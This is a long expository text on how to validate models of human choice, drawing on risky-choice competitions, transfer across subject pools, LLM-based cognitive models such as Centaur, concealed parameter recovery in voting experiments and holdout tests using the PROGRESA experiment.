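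Researchers compared theories of choice by using neural networks with progressively fewer constraints. The first network could learn any utility function but otherwise had to follow expected utility theory. The second could also learn any probability-weighting function, as in prospect theory. The third could assign any value to a gamble, as long as that value did not depend on the other gamble. The fourth could use all the information about both gambles without restriction.

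With training sets the size of earlier experiments, theories devised by people predicted better than the more flexible networks. With more training data, the networks predicted better. A learned utility function overtook the classic formulas with about a quarter of the data, and a learned weighting function did so with about a fifth. BEAST led when data were scarce but fell behind the unrestricted network as the data grew. Cumulative prospect theory, now the standard version, predicted better than the original version on small samples and slightly worse on large ones, so its reputation may be partly due to the size of the experiments that tested it.

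The largest gain came from letting each gamble's value depend on the other gamble. The unrestricted network predicted the majority's choice on 84.8% of test problems, compared with 81.4% for expected utility with a learned utility function and 82.3% for prospect theory with learned functions. Peterson and colleagues then built a simpler model with the same property, the mixture of theories. It has two utility functions and two weighting functions, and small networks set the blend of these functions for each pair of gambles. When one gamble is better than the other in every outcome, the model instead predicts a fixed rate of mistakes. The mixture of theories did about as well as the unrestricted network (84.2%) and needed less data. It also beat a more general model that contains it as a special case.

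Stahl's richer models forecast worse than expected utility, but he estimated each person's parameters from only 50 choices, whereas these networks learned one function for everybody from thousands of problems. Flexibility helps when there are enough data to determine the flexible part of the model, and a well-chosen restriction reduces the amount needed.

Restrictions from theory can still help at this scale. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) found that starting the learning from a cognitive model reduced prediction error even on a dataset this large. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) published the 2018 competition report as *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, which names the winning combination BEAST-GB and tests it on two large datasets. BEAST-GB predicted better than dozens of behavioural models and better than neural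 networks trained on extensive data, even where BEAST's own predictions were poor. A theory that is too inaccurate to win on its own can therefore still give a learning algorithm information that it would not otherwise extract from the data.

### The Random Rule Model and its 50 splits

Seror (2026), in *A Random Rule Model*, takes another route to a flexible but readable model. It assumes that people switch among 12 simple rules, such as "take the gamble with the higher maximum" or "take the gamble with the higher minimum". A rule abstains when it cannot separate the options. Two of the rules stand for inattention: one always picks the left option and the other always picks the right. The predicted probability is

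P(left) = total weight of the rules that pick left / total weight of the rules that pick either side

The rules have no parameters, but the formula that sets the weights has 143. Its inputs are 12 features of the problem, such as the gap in expected value.

Seror tested the model on Peterson and colleagues' 9,831 problems with the following protocol:

1. Divide the problems at random into 90% for training and 10% for testing. Do this 50 times, independently.
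2. Within each training set, fit the model to 80% of the problems with each of several learning rates (the size of the steps that the fitting algorithm takes) and record the error on the other 20%.
3. Choose the learning rate with the lowest error in step 2, averaged over all 50 divisions.
4. Refit the model to each full training set at that rate, score it on the test set, and average the 50 scores.

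The extra fitting in step 2 corrects a weakness in the original study, which, as Seror points out, chose learning rates by their error on the test data. A small leak remains because step 3 pools all the divisions, so a problem in one division's test set still influences the choice of learning rate through the other divisions. This can have little effect when there is only one setting to choose, from a short list of values. The 50 scores are also not independent, since each problem appears in about five test sets.

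| Model | What it can learn | Mean squared error on test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Any utility function | 0.0222 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | Any utility and weighting functions, applied cumulatively | 0.0215 |
| Prospect theory | Any utility and weighting functions | 0.0206 |
| Separate valuation | Any value for each gamble on its own | 0.0192 |
| Unrestricted network | Any function of both gambles | 0.0134 |
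| Random Rule Model | Weights on 12 fixed rules | 0.0117 |
| Mixture of theories | Two utility and two weighting functions, and how to blend them | 0.0114 |

The mixture of theories outperforms the Random Rule Model by only 2.5%, and it had the advantage of a learning rate chosen by test error. Seror chose the rate this way, as the original study had done, because the mixture's software did not allow the validation step. With less than about 70% of the data, the Random Rule Model predicted better.

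Its readability is limited, however, because the two inattention rules carry about 54% of the weight. Some online participants surely clicked without reading, but Seror concedes that these rules, which are always available, may also absorb errors that the other ten cannot explain. Without the two rules, the error rises to 0.0201.

Peterson and colleagues treated their unrestricted network's score as an estimate of the best score any theory could reach. Seror reports that boosted decision trees, given summary statistics of each problem, scored 0.0096, well below the score of every model in the table. Even with thousands of problems, the score of one flexible algorithm is a poor estimate of the best possible score.

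### Can a model be more precise than people are consistent?

If experimenters asked the same questions again, the share of people choosing each option would differ somewhat, and no model whose only input is the problem can predict the difference. Sifar and Srivastava measured this difference for choices from description. They gave 58 people the 60 problems from the 2010 competition over three weekly sessions, so that everyone answered half of the problems twice, at least a week apart. Across problems, the shares choosing the risky option in the two sittings correlated at 0.85. The mean squared difference between them was 0.0116, and the majority choice changed on 18% of problems.

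The reported correlations between published models' predictions and people's choices are 0.92 to 0.95, higher than the correlation between people's own repeated choices. Sifar and Srivastava conclude that this precision is illusory and that the models have probably overfitted. In their own test, the 2010 winner correlated at 0.93 with the data it was fitted to, but only at 0.84 and 0.87 when they fitted it to one sitting and predicted the other.

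They also use a mathematical limit. If two sittings correlate at r, and a model correlates at s with one of them, its correlation with the other cannot exceed

rs + √((1 − r²)(1 − s²))

With r = 0.85 and s = 0.98, the limit is 0.94, so a model that scores near-perfectly in one sitting must score lower in the other.

A model's correlation with either sitting can exceed the retest correlation, because both sittings are noisy measurements of the same underlying shares and a model's prediction need not contain any noise. If the noise in the two sittings is independent and equally large, a model that predicted the underlying shares exactly would correlate with either sitting at √0.85, or 0.92. Its squared error would be 0.0058, half the squared difference between the sittings. By that standard, the published scores are high but not impossible.

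The ceiling also depends on how many people answer each problem. Only about 29 people answered each problem twice, and chance differences shrink in larger samples. Sample size also explains part of the drop across sittings, because the 0.93 figure comes from data in which all 58 people answered every problem.

Sifar and Srivastava also argue that differences of up to 15% between models with errors near 0.02 are unreliable. They may be unreliable when the test has few problems, but noise in the answers adds the same expected amount to every model's error, so a test with enough problems can still detect a small difference. Detecting a lead of 2.5% would not show whether it matters to a theory of choice.

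Their comparison of 16 models, from expected value to recent theories, is harder to dismiss. They fitted the models to the 2010 data and used them to predict their own participants' choices on the same problems. Maximising expected value came close to the retest benchmark for the group's choices. Later theories barely improved on expected value for the group, but they predicted individuals better.

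### Different problems, different winners

A large comparison by He, Analytis and Bhatia (2022) contradicts the competitions' results. They assembled 19 datasets with more than 1,800 problems and tested 58 models on individuals' choices. Each problem was a single choice between gambles with at most two outcomes. A version of cumulative prospect theory came first, both on problems with only gains and on those mixing gains and losses. All the top models transformed both payoffs and probabilities, and He and colleagues inferred that these transformations are key to predicting choice.

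An earlier comparison left out BEAST because it excluded models that need simulation to produce a prediction. Agassi and Plonsky (2024) added BEAST to the comparison in *Beyond analytic bounds*. They first dropped three datasets with mislabelled problems and a fourth in which questions that people had answered twice caused leakage. On the remaining 15 datasets, with 1,565 problems, BEAST did poorly on gains and moderately well on mixed problems. AdaBEAST, a more adjustable version, ranked tenth on gains and fifth on mixed problems. Prospect theory still came first, although its lead over AdaBEAST on gains was not significant at the 5% level.

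The ranking depended heavily on where the problems came from. BEAST did worst on problems that researchers had designed to show how context shifts people's choices. In the only two datasets made up entirely of randomly selected problems, AdaBEAST beat all 58 rivals. Two datasets are weak evidence, and one of them comes from the research that produced BEAST. Plonsky also co-developed BEAST, and the pair built AdaBEAST for this comparison.

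The ranking also depended on whose choices were being predicted. He and colleagues had tested models on new choices by people whose other choices were in the training data. When Agassi and Plonsky predicted the choices of people who had contributed no training data, BEAST and AdaBEAST rose into the top three on mixed problems and did not differ significantly from prospect theory. On gains, a theory in which people attend to the most striking payoffs ranked first. AdaBEAST does well without transforming payoffs or probabilities, so the finding that these transformations are essential holds only for the models He and colleagues included.

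A competition prevents entrants from tuning their models to the test answers, but the results still depend on the organisers' choice of problems. Entrants build models for the kind of problem published and are tested on more of the same kind. A win in 2018 shows that a model predicts average choices on problems from the organisers' space. It gives little evidence of how well the model would predict choices on problems written by another laboratory, or choices that are not between a pair of gambles on a screen. Random splits of one large dataset have the same limitation. The mixture of theories had the lowest error of the seven models in Seror's table, but the highest when Seror applied all seven, without refitting, to 180 problems from the 2018 competition data.

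## Predicting choices in settings the model has not seen

A random split could not have shown how badly the mixture of theories would do on another laboratory's problems, because it puts answers from one experiment in both the training and test data. The two sets therefore share the same pool of participants, range of prizes, instructions and task design. A model can score well on such a test by learning how online workers answer one kind of question about small sums, even if it cannot predict which insurance policy a farmer will buy.

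A test across settings fits a model without any data from one setting, then measures how well it predicts choices there. A setting, which statisticians call a domain, might be one subject pool, one way of wording the questions or one menu of options. Unlike in an ordinary held-out test, the training and test observations come from different distributions.

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2025) develops a formal test of how well models predict choices in settings they have not seen, and uses it to compare economic theories with machine learning. Wu (2026), a co-author, gives the latest version in *Computational Methods in Economics*, with a simple example. People in one pool value a 50% chance of $10 at $3. Expected utility fits this answer exactly with a utility exponent of about 0.58. (With Wu's own exponent, 0.36, the gamble would be worth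 only $1.46.) A decision tree, an algorithm that sorts gambles into groups and predicts one value per group, also fits exactly if it predicts $3 for every gamble. In a second pool, people value the same gamble at $4, so both models are wrong by $1. People in a third pool value a different gamble, which pays $20 with probability 0.1 and otherwise $10, at $11. Expected utility predicts $10.87. The tree still predicts $3, although the gamble cannot pay less than $10.

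### Three measures of transfer

The basic measure is the transfer error, the average error in a target domain of a model fitted in another domain. Its size depends on how large the prizes are and how much people in the target domain disagree, so Wu also reports two ratios:

transfer deterioration = transfer error / error of the same model refitted to the target domain

transfer shortfall = transfer error / error of the best available model fitted to the target domain

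Suppose expected utility, fitted to answers from Germany, has a typical error of $6 in Japan. Refitted to the Japanese answers, it would have an error of $5, and the best model fitted there would have an error of $4. The deterioration is then 6/5 = 1.2 and the shortfall is 6/4 = 1.5. A deterioration near 1 means that refitting the model to data from the target domain would reduce its error only a little. A model that predicts badly everywhere also has a deterioration near 1, so a value near 1 does not show that the model is good.

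### Forecasting the error in a new domain

Testing a model in one new country shows how well it predicts there, but a good result may be luck. Andrews and colleagues instead forecast the range of errors to expect when the training and target domains are both random draws.

The forecast relies on an assumption called exchangeability. In the simplest case, each domain is an independent draw from a fixed population of domains, and the observations are then drawn within it. The domains may differ in any way, as long as nothing known beforehand distinguishes the target from the others. A time trend would violate the assumption, and so would running studies where experimenters expect large effects, as happened in a series of energy conservation experiments that Wu mentions.

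With n domains and one training domain at a time, the method works as follows:

1. Fit the model in one domain and record its error in each of the others.
2. Repeat with every domain as the training domain. With 44 domains, this gives 44 × 43 = 1,892 errors.
3. Take the 5th and 95th percentiles of these errors as the ends of the interval.

The interval covers 90% of the recorded errors, but the guarantee for a new domain is slightly weaker. A 45th domain would bring the number of possible training and target pairs to 45 × 44 = 1,980, and the researcher has seen only 1,892 of them, a share of 43/45. The guaranteed coverage is therefore 0.9 × 43/45, or 86%. The full proof takes more work, because the interval itself depends on which domain is the unseen one. For r training domains and an interval that runs from the (1 − τ) to the τ quantile, the general formula is

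guaranteed coverage = (2τ − 1)(n − r)/(n + 1)

The guarantee holds for any model and any number of observations per domain. Adding domains makes the endpoints of the interval more reliable but does not shrink the interval to a point, because a model transfers better between some pairs of domains than others.

### Economic models against black boxes

Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, lists bargaining, choice under uncertainty, and people's future jobs and wages among the things machine learning now predicts better than classic economic models do. For risky choice, most such comparisons have stayed within a single domain. Wu compares the two approaches across 44 subject pools from 14 published papers. One of those papers supplied 30 of the pools, each from a different country. Each pool contains between 72 and 8,906 answers, in which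 people give the cash value of a gamble with two possible outcomes.

The economic models are expected utility with one parameter and cumulative prospect theory with up to four. The "black boxes" are general-purpose algorithms with no economic content: a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and kernel regression, which predicts from the answers to similar gambles. Both used default settings, because tuning them within the training pool made their predictions in new settings worse.

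Wu used ten-fold cross-validation within each pool. Both black-box models had lower errors than both economic models in 38 of the 44 pools, but the differences were small. The next table shows the average error within a pool relative to the random forest's, followed by the 86% forecast intervals for transfer.

| Model | Error within a pool | Transfer error ($) | Transfer shortfall | Transfer deterioration |
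|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.21 | 2.56–16.41 | 1.04–2.14 | 1.00–1.30 |
| Prospect theory, one parameter | 1.12 | 2.50–15.83 | 1.03–2.54 | 1.00–1.47 |
| Prospect theory, four parameters | 1.06 | 2.46–15.99 | 1.02–2.62 | 1.00–1.82 |
| Random forest | 1 | 2.71–31.39 | 1.02–6.42 | 1.02–6.42 |
| Kernel regression | about 1 | 2.75–33.62 | 1.02–5.33 | 1.01–5.29 |

The lower ends of the intervals are almost the same, so all the models transfer about equally well under favourable conditions, but the upper ends differ greatly. The random forest had a lower transfer error than four-parameter prospect theory in about 35% of the pairs, but it was rarely much better and sometimes far worse, with an error up to 32.8 times as large. Expected utility had the largest error within pools but the lowest upper end for shortfall. A researcher who cares about the worst cases would therefore choose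 a different model from one who looks only at cross-validated error.

The test within pools was also easy for the black boxes. In the 30-country study, between 61 and 204 people in each country valued the same 24 or 28 gambles. A random split of their answers leaves every gamble in both the training and the test data, so an algorithm can do well by memorising the average answer to each gamble. Even so, four-parameter prospect theory came within 6% of the forest's performance.

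Both ratios divide by an error on data used for fitting, which overfitting could make too small, but that bias should be slight here. If a forest learns 28 averages from about 2,700 answers, its error on those answers is lower than its error on new ones by roughly 2 × 28/2,700 of the noise variance, or 2%, which is far too little to produce a shortfall of 6.

### How far the result depends on the sampling assumption

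Exchangeability is questionable for these data because 870 of the 1,892 pairs transfer a model from one country to another within the same study, with the same gambles and procedure. Wu therefore repeated the analysis, treating each of the 14 papers as one domain, and the black boxes again transferred worse. With so few domains, the guaranteed coverage falls to 78%.

Wu also allowed the target to come from a different population. The method then weights the observed domains by how much more likely each would be in the new population. The right weights are usually unknown, so Wu looked for those that make each model's upper limit as high as possible. Four-parameter prospect theory had a lower worst-case limit than the random forest on all three measures, at every percentile from the median up, however uneven the weights were allowed to be. In a stricter comparison, Wu applied the same weights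 to both models and chose them to favour the forest. Prospect theory still had the lower limit from about the 95th percentile up for raw error, the 87th for shortfall and the 65th for deterioration.

This is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on exactly how representative the 44 pools are. But reweighting only changes how much each observed error counts. If every observed domain is an experiment with stylised gambles, reweighting cannot provide the error in predicting a purchase of real insurance.

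### Overfitting or a failure to extrapolate

Wu's test with the 30-country study suggests that the black boxes' poor transfer was not due to overfitting to peculiarities of the training pool. In that study, the people change from pool to pool but the gambles hardly do, so black boxes that had overfitted to one country's habits should have transferred badly there too. Instead, the intervals for transfer error were indistinguishable across the models, and those for the two ratios were much closer than before.

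Wu then did the reverse, treating each of the 24 gambles common to all the countries as its own domain and pooling the answers from every country. The economic models transferred much better than the black boxes, by an even wider margin than in the main analysis. A random forest trained on a single gamble can only predict the same value for every other gamble, which puts it at an extreme disadvantage. But the economic models still did better when Wu trained on three or five gambles.

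So the black boxes predicted poorly when the gambles were new, but not when only the people were. When the gambles stay the same, every model's error is about as large as the difference between the new people and the old. Predicting choices in new gambles requires a way to extend what was learned from the old ones, and a theory provides a formula for this while a memorised list of averages does not.

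A third analysis measured how well the gambles alone predict the ratio of the random forest's error to prospect theory's. Predicting the same ratio for every pair gave a mean squared error of 2.57. Using features of the training gambles cut this to 0.98, and adding features of the target gambles cut it to 0.76. The target features alone barely helped. These errors may be too low if the cross-validation divided pairs at random, because pairs with the same training pool would then fall on both sides of the split.

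Whether the larger prize varied among the training gambles explained much of the pattern. It did not vary within three of the pools, so an algorithm trained on one of them could not learn that people pay more for larger prizes, however many answers it had. The forest's error averaged 5.47 times prospect theory's in the 129 pairs that used one of these pools for training, and 1.43 times in the other 1,763. Those 129 pairs are 7% of the total, so they may account for much of the forest's high upper limit.

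A modeller who wants a flexible algorithm to transfer should therefore collect more varied problems before collecting more answers to the same ones. Training on three randomly chosen pools instead of one considerably narrowed the forest's interval in Wu's tests, but the economic models still did better. Wu did not test hybrids such as BEAST-GB, which feed a theory's predictions to an algorithm. The economic models are flexible too. With four parameters, prospect theory can come close to many possible patterns of answers to two-outcome gambles. Its advantage in transfer seems to come from how it links one gamble to another.

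### Transfer between games and between tasks

Other researchers have tested models on different tasks rather than on different people. Wu cites Külpmann and Kuzmics, who fitted models to games with two actions per player and tested them on games with three, and Natenzon, who fitted models to four menus of options and predicted choices from a fifth. Wu also cites Gechter and colleagues, who studied cash payments to poor families and found that structural economic models gave better policy recommendations in new places than black-box methods did.

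Two recent studies applied the same kind of test to choices made by language models instead of people. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (Dong, Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) fitted a behavioural model to several decision problems, then compared its accuracy on a different problem with that of a model trained directly on that problem. It found substantial and systematic losses in accuracy across seven standard economic problems, even between problems with equivalent structures.

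Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, report a more favourable result. They fitted a model of preferences and decision errors to language models' play in three games about shared resources and group contributions. A model fitted in one game kept some of its predictive value in the others. Preferences measured with 15 standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently predict play.

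The two studies are compatible, since a model can predict usefully in a new game and still do much worse than one fitted to that game. Abels and colleagues also gave each agent a written persona with set priorities, which may have made its behaviour more stable across games.

### Language models trained on human choices

A model of risky choice takes prizes and probabilities as inputs, so it can't predict how people will do on a memory test. Researchers can describe almost any experiment to a language model, because it takes text as input. In *Turning large language models into cognitive models* (2023), Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz fitted a logistic regression to predict people's choices from the numbers that an existing language model computes internally when it reads a choice problem. Their model, CENTaUR, predicted held-out choices in Peterson and colleagues' large dataset slightly better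 than BEAST. It also predicted choices in a task it had not been trained on.

The 2025 model, Centaur, is far broader. Binz and colleagues describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Nature). They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. Centaur predicted held-out people's choices better than specialised cognitive models did in nearly every experiment. But this test split the data only by person, so the held-out people had done the same experiments as the people in the training data.

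Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on a familiar learning task with a new cover story, a gambling task with an added option, and a test of logical reasoning, a domain absent from their training set. Centaur still predicted people's answers better than the original Llama did. These results are stronger evidence of transfer than those from the split by person, but a few selected experiments cannot show how much the errors would vary across psychology.

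Critics have since found settings where Centaur does not behave like a person. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues report in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that it could recall up to 256 digits, while people manage about seven. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the description of a task with an instruction to give one fixed answer, but Centaur often responded as if it were still doing the original task. It may therefore rely partly on patterns in the transcript, which includes the person's earlier choices, rather than on the instructions. Such patterns can predict the next choice well in a familiar kind of experiment, but they are of little use when only the instructions show that the setting has changed.

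### Leakage through pretraining

An experiment left out of the 160 used to train Centaur may still have been in the training data of the underlying language model. Companies train such models on enormous amounts of text, largely from the web, where psychologists and economists publish their experiments, data and conclusions. A famous choice problem may have appeared there many times, along with the usual answer. Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan argue in *Large Language Models: An Applied Econometric Framework* that a test of a language model's predictions is valid only if the test data do not overlap with its training data. They recommend models with documented training data, because outside researchers cannot check for overlap in most commercial models.

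In *Teaching to the Test*, Dunn, Meade and colleagues (2025) looked for the problem by having language models classify passages from the minutes of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee. They compared accuracy on minutes the models might have seen in training with accuracy on new ones, and some of the models did worse on the new minutes. Although the task did not involve predicting choices, a researcher could make the same comparison between published and new choice experiments, provided the two sets are equally hard to predict.

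A convincing unseen test of a model like Centaur would use an experiment run after the model's training data were collected. The task design also has to be new, because participants in a repeat of a well-known experiment will probably answer much as the original ones did, and a model could succeed by recalling the published result. The researchers should record the model's predictions before they collect the answers. Once they publish the results, the experiment can no longer serve as an unseen test for models trained later.

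## Tests that withhold a known cost or treatment group

Experimenters set some quantities that analysts of ordinary data have to estimate, such as an item's value to a bidder or a person's cost of voting. An analyst can therefore test a model by treating one of these quantities as unknown, estimating it from people's choices along with the model's other parameters, and comparing the estimate with the true value. The analyst can fit the model to all the choices because only the true value is held out.

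Merlo and Palfrey (2013), in *External Validation of Voter Turnout Models by Concealed Parameter Recovery*, named the method and applied it to voting. They cite an earlier example by Bajari and Hortaçsu (2005), who estimated bidders' valuations from their bids in auction experiments and compared these estimates with the valuations the experimenters had assigned. They also cite Armantier (2002), which shows why such checks are useful. Armantier took bids from an experiment in which the item had the same value for everyone and ran the standard tests that economists use on real auctions. The tests could not reject the false hypothesis that each bidder had their own private value.

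### Four accounts of why people vote

The data come from an experiment by Levine and Palfrey (2007), in *The Paradox of Voter Participation*. Merlo and Palfrey used 1,500 of its elections, with 9, 27 or 51 voters each. In every election, the experimenters randomly divided the subjects into a larger and a smaller party and gave each person a cost of voting, drawn at random between 0 and 0.55. Everyone then chose to vote for their party or abstain. Each member of the winning party received 1, each member of the losing party received nothing, and everyone received 0.5 in a tie. Those who had voted also paid their cost. For each size of electorate, some elections were lopsided (such as 3 against 6) and others were close (such as 4 against 5).

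(Merlo and Palfrey give the number of decisions as 30,900. Their counts of elections add up to only 29,100, but the log-likelihoods they report fit the larger number. With 29,100 decisions, those scores would be barely better than a coin toss.)

They compared four models:

| Model | Why a person votes | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | The vote may change the result | 2 |
| Altruistic | The same, with some weight on what other party members gain | 3 |
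| Expressive | The same, plus a fixed benefit from the act of voting | 3 |
| Ethical | The person follows the rule that would be best for the party if every member followed it | 2 |

All four are quantal response equilibria, so people respond to costs and benefits with some noise and correctly anticipate how often others vote. In the instrumental model, a person with cost c votes with probability

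P(vote) = 1 / (1 + exp(λ(c − π/2)))

where π is the chance that the vote makes or breaks a tie, either of which is worth 0.5 to the voter. Take a member of the smaller party in an election of 3 against 6. At the turnout rates Levine and Palfrey observed, π is about 0.43, so a vote is worth about 0.22 on average. With the fitted precision of 4.05, the person votes 62% of the time if the cost is 0.10 and 32% of the time if it is 0.40.

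Merlo and Palfrey fitted the models without using the costs that individual voters had drawn, and treated the 0.55 ceiling on those costs as unknown. Voters' choices still contain information about the ceiling, because the value of winning is known and a single vote is less likely to be decisive in a larger electorate. The change in turnout across elections therefore indicates how large the costs are relative to the value of winning.

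### The same turnout from very different costs

| Model | Estimated cost ceiling (true value 0.55) | Standard error | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | 0.573 | 0.017 | −20,132.13 |
| Altruistic | 0.590 | 0.021 | −20,131.84 |
| Expressive | 0.837 | 0.295 | −20,132.01 |
| Ethical | 5.904 | 0.220 | −20,150.64 |

All four models reproduce the overall turnout of 0.37, and each comes within about 0.02 of the average turnout for each electorate size. But the ethical model's estimate of the cost ceiling is nearly eleven times the true value and more than 24 standard errors from it.

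The ethical model predicts far too much voting at the true costs. In the election of 3 against 6, one more vote from the smaller party is worth about 0.22 to each of its three members, or 0.65 in total. That is more than the highest possible cost, so the party's best rule is for everyone to vote. But only 44% of the smaller party voted. The model can match this only if the costs are set much higher than they were.

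The other three models are nearly the same model, so their success is less impressive than it looks. The altruistic and expressive models both contain the instrumental model as a special case, and neither extra parameter differs significantly from zero. The expressive model's estimate is within one standard error of the true value only because the standard error is so large. A higher cost ceiling and a benefit from voting largely cancel out, so the data cannot separate them. With a ceiling of 0.837 and a fitted benefit of 0.132, the average net cost of voting is 0.287, the same as the average cost in the instrumental model.

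The test was also not entirely blind. Levine and Palfrey had already found that the instrumental model with logit noise fits these data well when the analyst knows the costs, so an estimate near 0.55 was likely. The test was more informative about the ethical model, which nobody had shown to fit the experiment at the true costs.

### Could the fit have separated the models?

Merlo and Palfrey write that standard in-sample tests of fit could not reject any of the models. They base this on turnout rates averaged over both parties and over close and lopsided elections. Such averages hide much of what the models should explain. In the lopsided elections with 27 voters, for instance, 38% of the smaller party voted but only 28% of the larger one.

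The ethical model's reported log-likelihood is 18.5 points lower than the instrumental model's. Both models have the same number of parameters, so the instrumental model is better by 37 points on both AIC and BIC. The observed choices are about 100 million times as probable under the instrumental model.

That ratio exaggerates the strength of the evidence, because the same people voted in many elections, so their decisions were not independent. Even if they had been, chance would move a lead of this size by about 6 points in either direction if the instrumental model is true. The lead is then about three times its standard error, which is strong evidence but much weaker than a lead of 24 standard errors would be. The ethical model also captures most of the pattern in the data. Predicting a turnout of 0.37 for everyone would score about −20,370, and the ethical model improves on that score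 by roughly nine-tenths as much as the instrumental model does.

Log-likelihood could have identified the better model here, and cross-validation would probably have given the same result, since two or three parameters can hardly overfit 30,900 decisions. But neither would have shown that the ethical model's estimate of costs was wrong by a factor of eleven. A model that fits only slightly worse than another can still get a parameter badly wrong, and for some purposes the parameter matters more than the fit.

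### The subsidy each model recommends

Merlo and Palfrey used each model to calculate the subsidy for voting that would raise turnout by ten percentage points, from 0.37 to 0.47. A subsidy of S lowers everyone's cost of voting by S, so they looked for the value of S at which the model's equilibrium turnout reaches 0.47.

The instrumental, altruistic and expressive models all give a subsidy of 0.13, and the ethical model gives 1.43. At 1.43, every subject in the experiment would have made money by voting, even if the vote had no effect on the result. Nearly everyone would then vote, so the policy would miss its target by about 50 points and pay eleven times as much per vote as necessary.

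A simpler calculation shifts the costs down by a tenth of their range and gives 0.06 for the instrumental model, which is too little. Some people respond weakly to costs, and each vote becomes less likely to be decisive as more people vote.

Because the three models are so similar, their agreement on 0.13 is not independent confirmation. Nobody paid the subsidy in the experiment, so 0.13 is an untested prediction. The ethical model's failure may be limited to the laboratory, where the experimenters assigned people to parties at random and gave them little reason to feel a duty to their side. Merlo and Palfrey note that a similar model reproduced most features of Texas referenda on liquor sales, while the instrumental model predicted narrower margins than occurred.

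The method still lacks a formal statistical test, especially for cases with several concealed parameters. It also requires an accurately measured quantity, which is rare outside the laboratory.

### Withholding a treatment group

When a government tests a policy on a randomly chosen group, a modeller can withhold that group's results, fit a model to the people who did not receive the policy, and predict how the treated group will respond. The modeller then compares the prediction with what happened. Because the groups were chosen at random, a bad prediction points to a fault in the model rather than a difference between the groups. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Todd and Wolpin, 2023) says the economist David Wise was the first to do this, in 1985, with an experiment on rent subsidies. Few others took up the idea for the next two decades.

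*Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (Todd and Wolpin, 2003) tested a model of family decisions with data from PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor families whose children attended school regularly. To evaluate the programme, the government randomly assigned 320 villages to receive it and 186 to serve as controls. Todd and Wolpin fitted their model to data from the control villages, and from the treatment villages before payments began. In the model, a couple decides each year whether to have another child and whether each existing child goes to school, stays at home or, from the age of 12, works for pay.

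None of these families had received a subsidy, so the model had to learn about subsidies from something else. Child wages served this purpose. Suppose a child has T hours, spends h of them at school and works the rest at wage w, and the family has other income y. With a subsidy of s per hour at school, the family can spend

y + w(T − h) + sh = (y + sT) + (w − s)(T − h)

The right-hand side describes a family with no subsidy, a slightly higher income and a lower child wage. If families treat a peso of subsidy like a peso of lost wages, researchers can use differences in wages and income to estimate how families would respond to a subsidy they have never been offered.

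The table gives attendance in the treatment villages in 1998, after payments began, and the effect of the subsidy in percentage points. The experimental effects are ranges because Todd and Wolpin estimated them in three ways: by comparing the treatment villages with the control villages, by comparing them with the year before, and by combining the two comparisons. The predicted effects are ranges over three groups of families who had received no subsidy.

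| Children | Actual attendance | Predicted attendance | Effect in the experiment | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls aged 12–15 | 74.4% | 74.9% | 7.9 to 11.5 | 6.4 to 10.1 |
| Boys aged 12–15 | 76.3% | 77.1% | 3.1 to 6.8 | 7.7 to 10.8 |
| Girls aged 13–15 who had finished grade 6 but were behind | 51.5% | 58.7% | 7.1 to 21.2 | 16.2 to 25.9 |
| Boys aged 13–15 who had finished grade 6 but were behind | 58.3% | 66.7% | 0.8 to 5.7 | 13.7 to 19.0 |

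The model's predictions of attendance with the subsidy are off by less than one point for the two larger groups. But attendance was already high without the subsidy, so a model can predict it well and still get the effect of the policy wrong. The predicted effect is about right for girls aged 12 to 15 but too large for boys, even though the predicted attendance rate for boys is almost as accurate. The model had underpredicted boys' attendance in the control villages by nearly four points, which partly offset its overestimate of the effect.

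The experiment is also an imprecise standard for boys. It compares only 262 boys in treatment villages with 182 in control villages, so the estimated effect of 3.8 points has a standard error of about 4. Todd and Wolpin used only families without land, and report that in the full sample the effects for boys were larger and similar to those for girls. The overprediction may therefore be partly chance. The data for boys are too imprecise to distinguish between two reasonably good models, though they could expose a very bad one.

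Todd and Wolpin built their model to evaluate policies that the government had not tried. Almost all younger children attended school anyway, so payments for the early grades changed little. The model predicts that dropping those payments and raising the later ones by 43% would increase the share of girls finishing grade 9 from 25.8% to 29.3%, and of boys from 28.0% to 31.8%, at slightly lower cost. The experiment offered only one schedule of payments, so it could not test this directly, and the main reason to believe the prediction is the model's performance on the withheld villages.

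A model can fit the control group well and still mispredict the effect of the treatment. In a study that Todd and Wolpin review, Choi (2018) fitted six versions of a model of work and welfare to the control group of an experiment in Minnesota. Some versions fitted that group very well. In the experiment, letting people keep more of their benefits when they worked led to a large fall in working hours, but the models predicted a small fall or a rise.

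Modellers cannot always withhold the treated group. For example, if people avoid a welfare programme because they find it embarrassing, only those who were offered it can reveal how strong that feeling is. In that case, the modeller can fit the model to the treated group and predict the control group. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012) did this with a scheme that paid Indian teachers according to their attendance, and their model predicted the control group accurately.

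### The Bayesian objection

Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2012) instead fitted their model to all of the PROGRESA data, from both treatment and control villages. This let them allow a subsidy to affect families differently from a wage, but it left no unseen families on which to test the model. They also recommended moving money from younger to older children.

There is a principled case for their choice. A Bayesian compares models by the averaged likelihood that BIC approximates, called the marginal likelihood. It already penalises needless flexibility, because a flexible model spreads its probability over many datasets that did not occur. It also splits into two factors:

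p(all data) = p(data used for fitting) × p(withheld data, given the data used for fitting)

A test on withheld data uses only the second factor and ignores the evidence about the model in the first. Schorfheide and Wolpin (2013) accept this argument in *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out*. They note that if the goal is to minimise expected squared error, any departure from the full Bayesian prediction makes the result worse.

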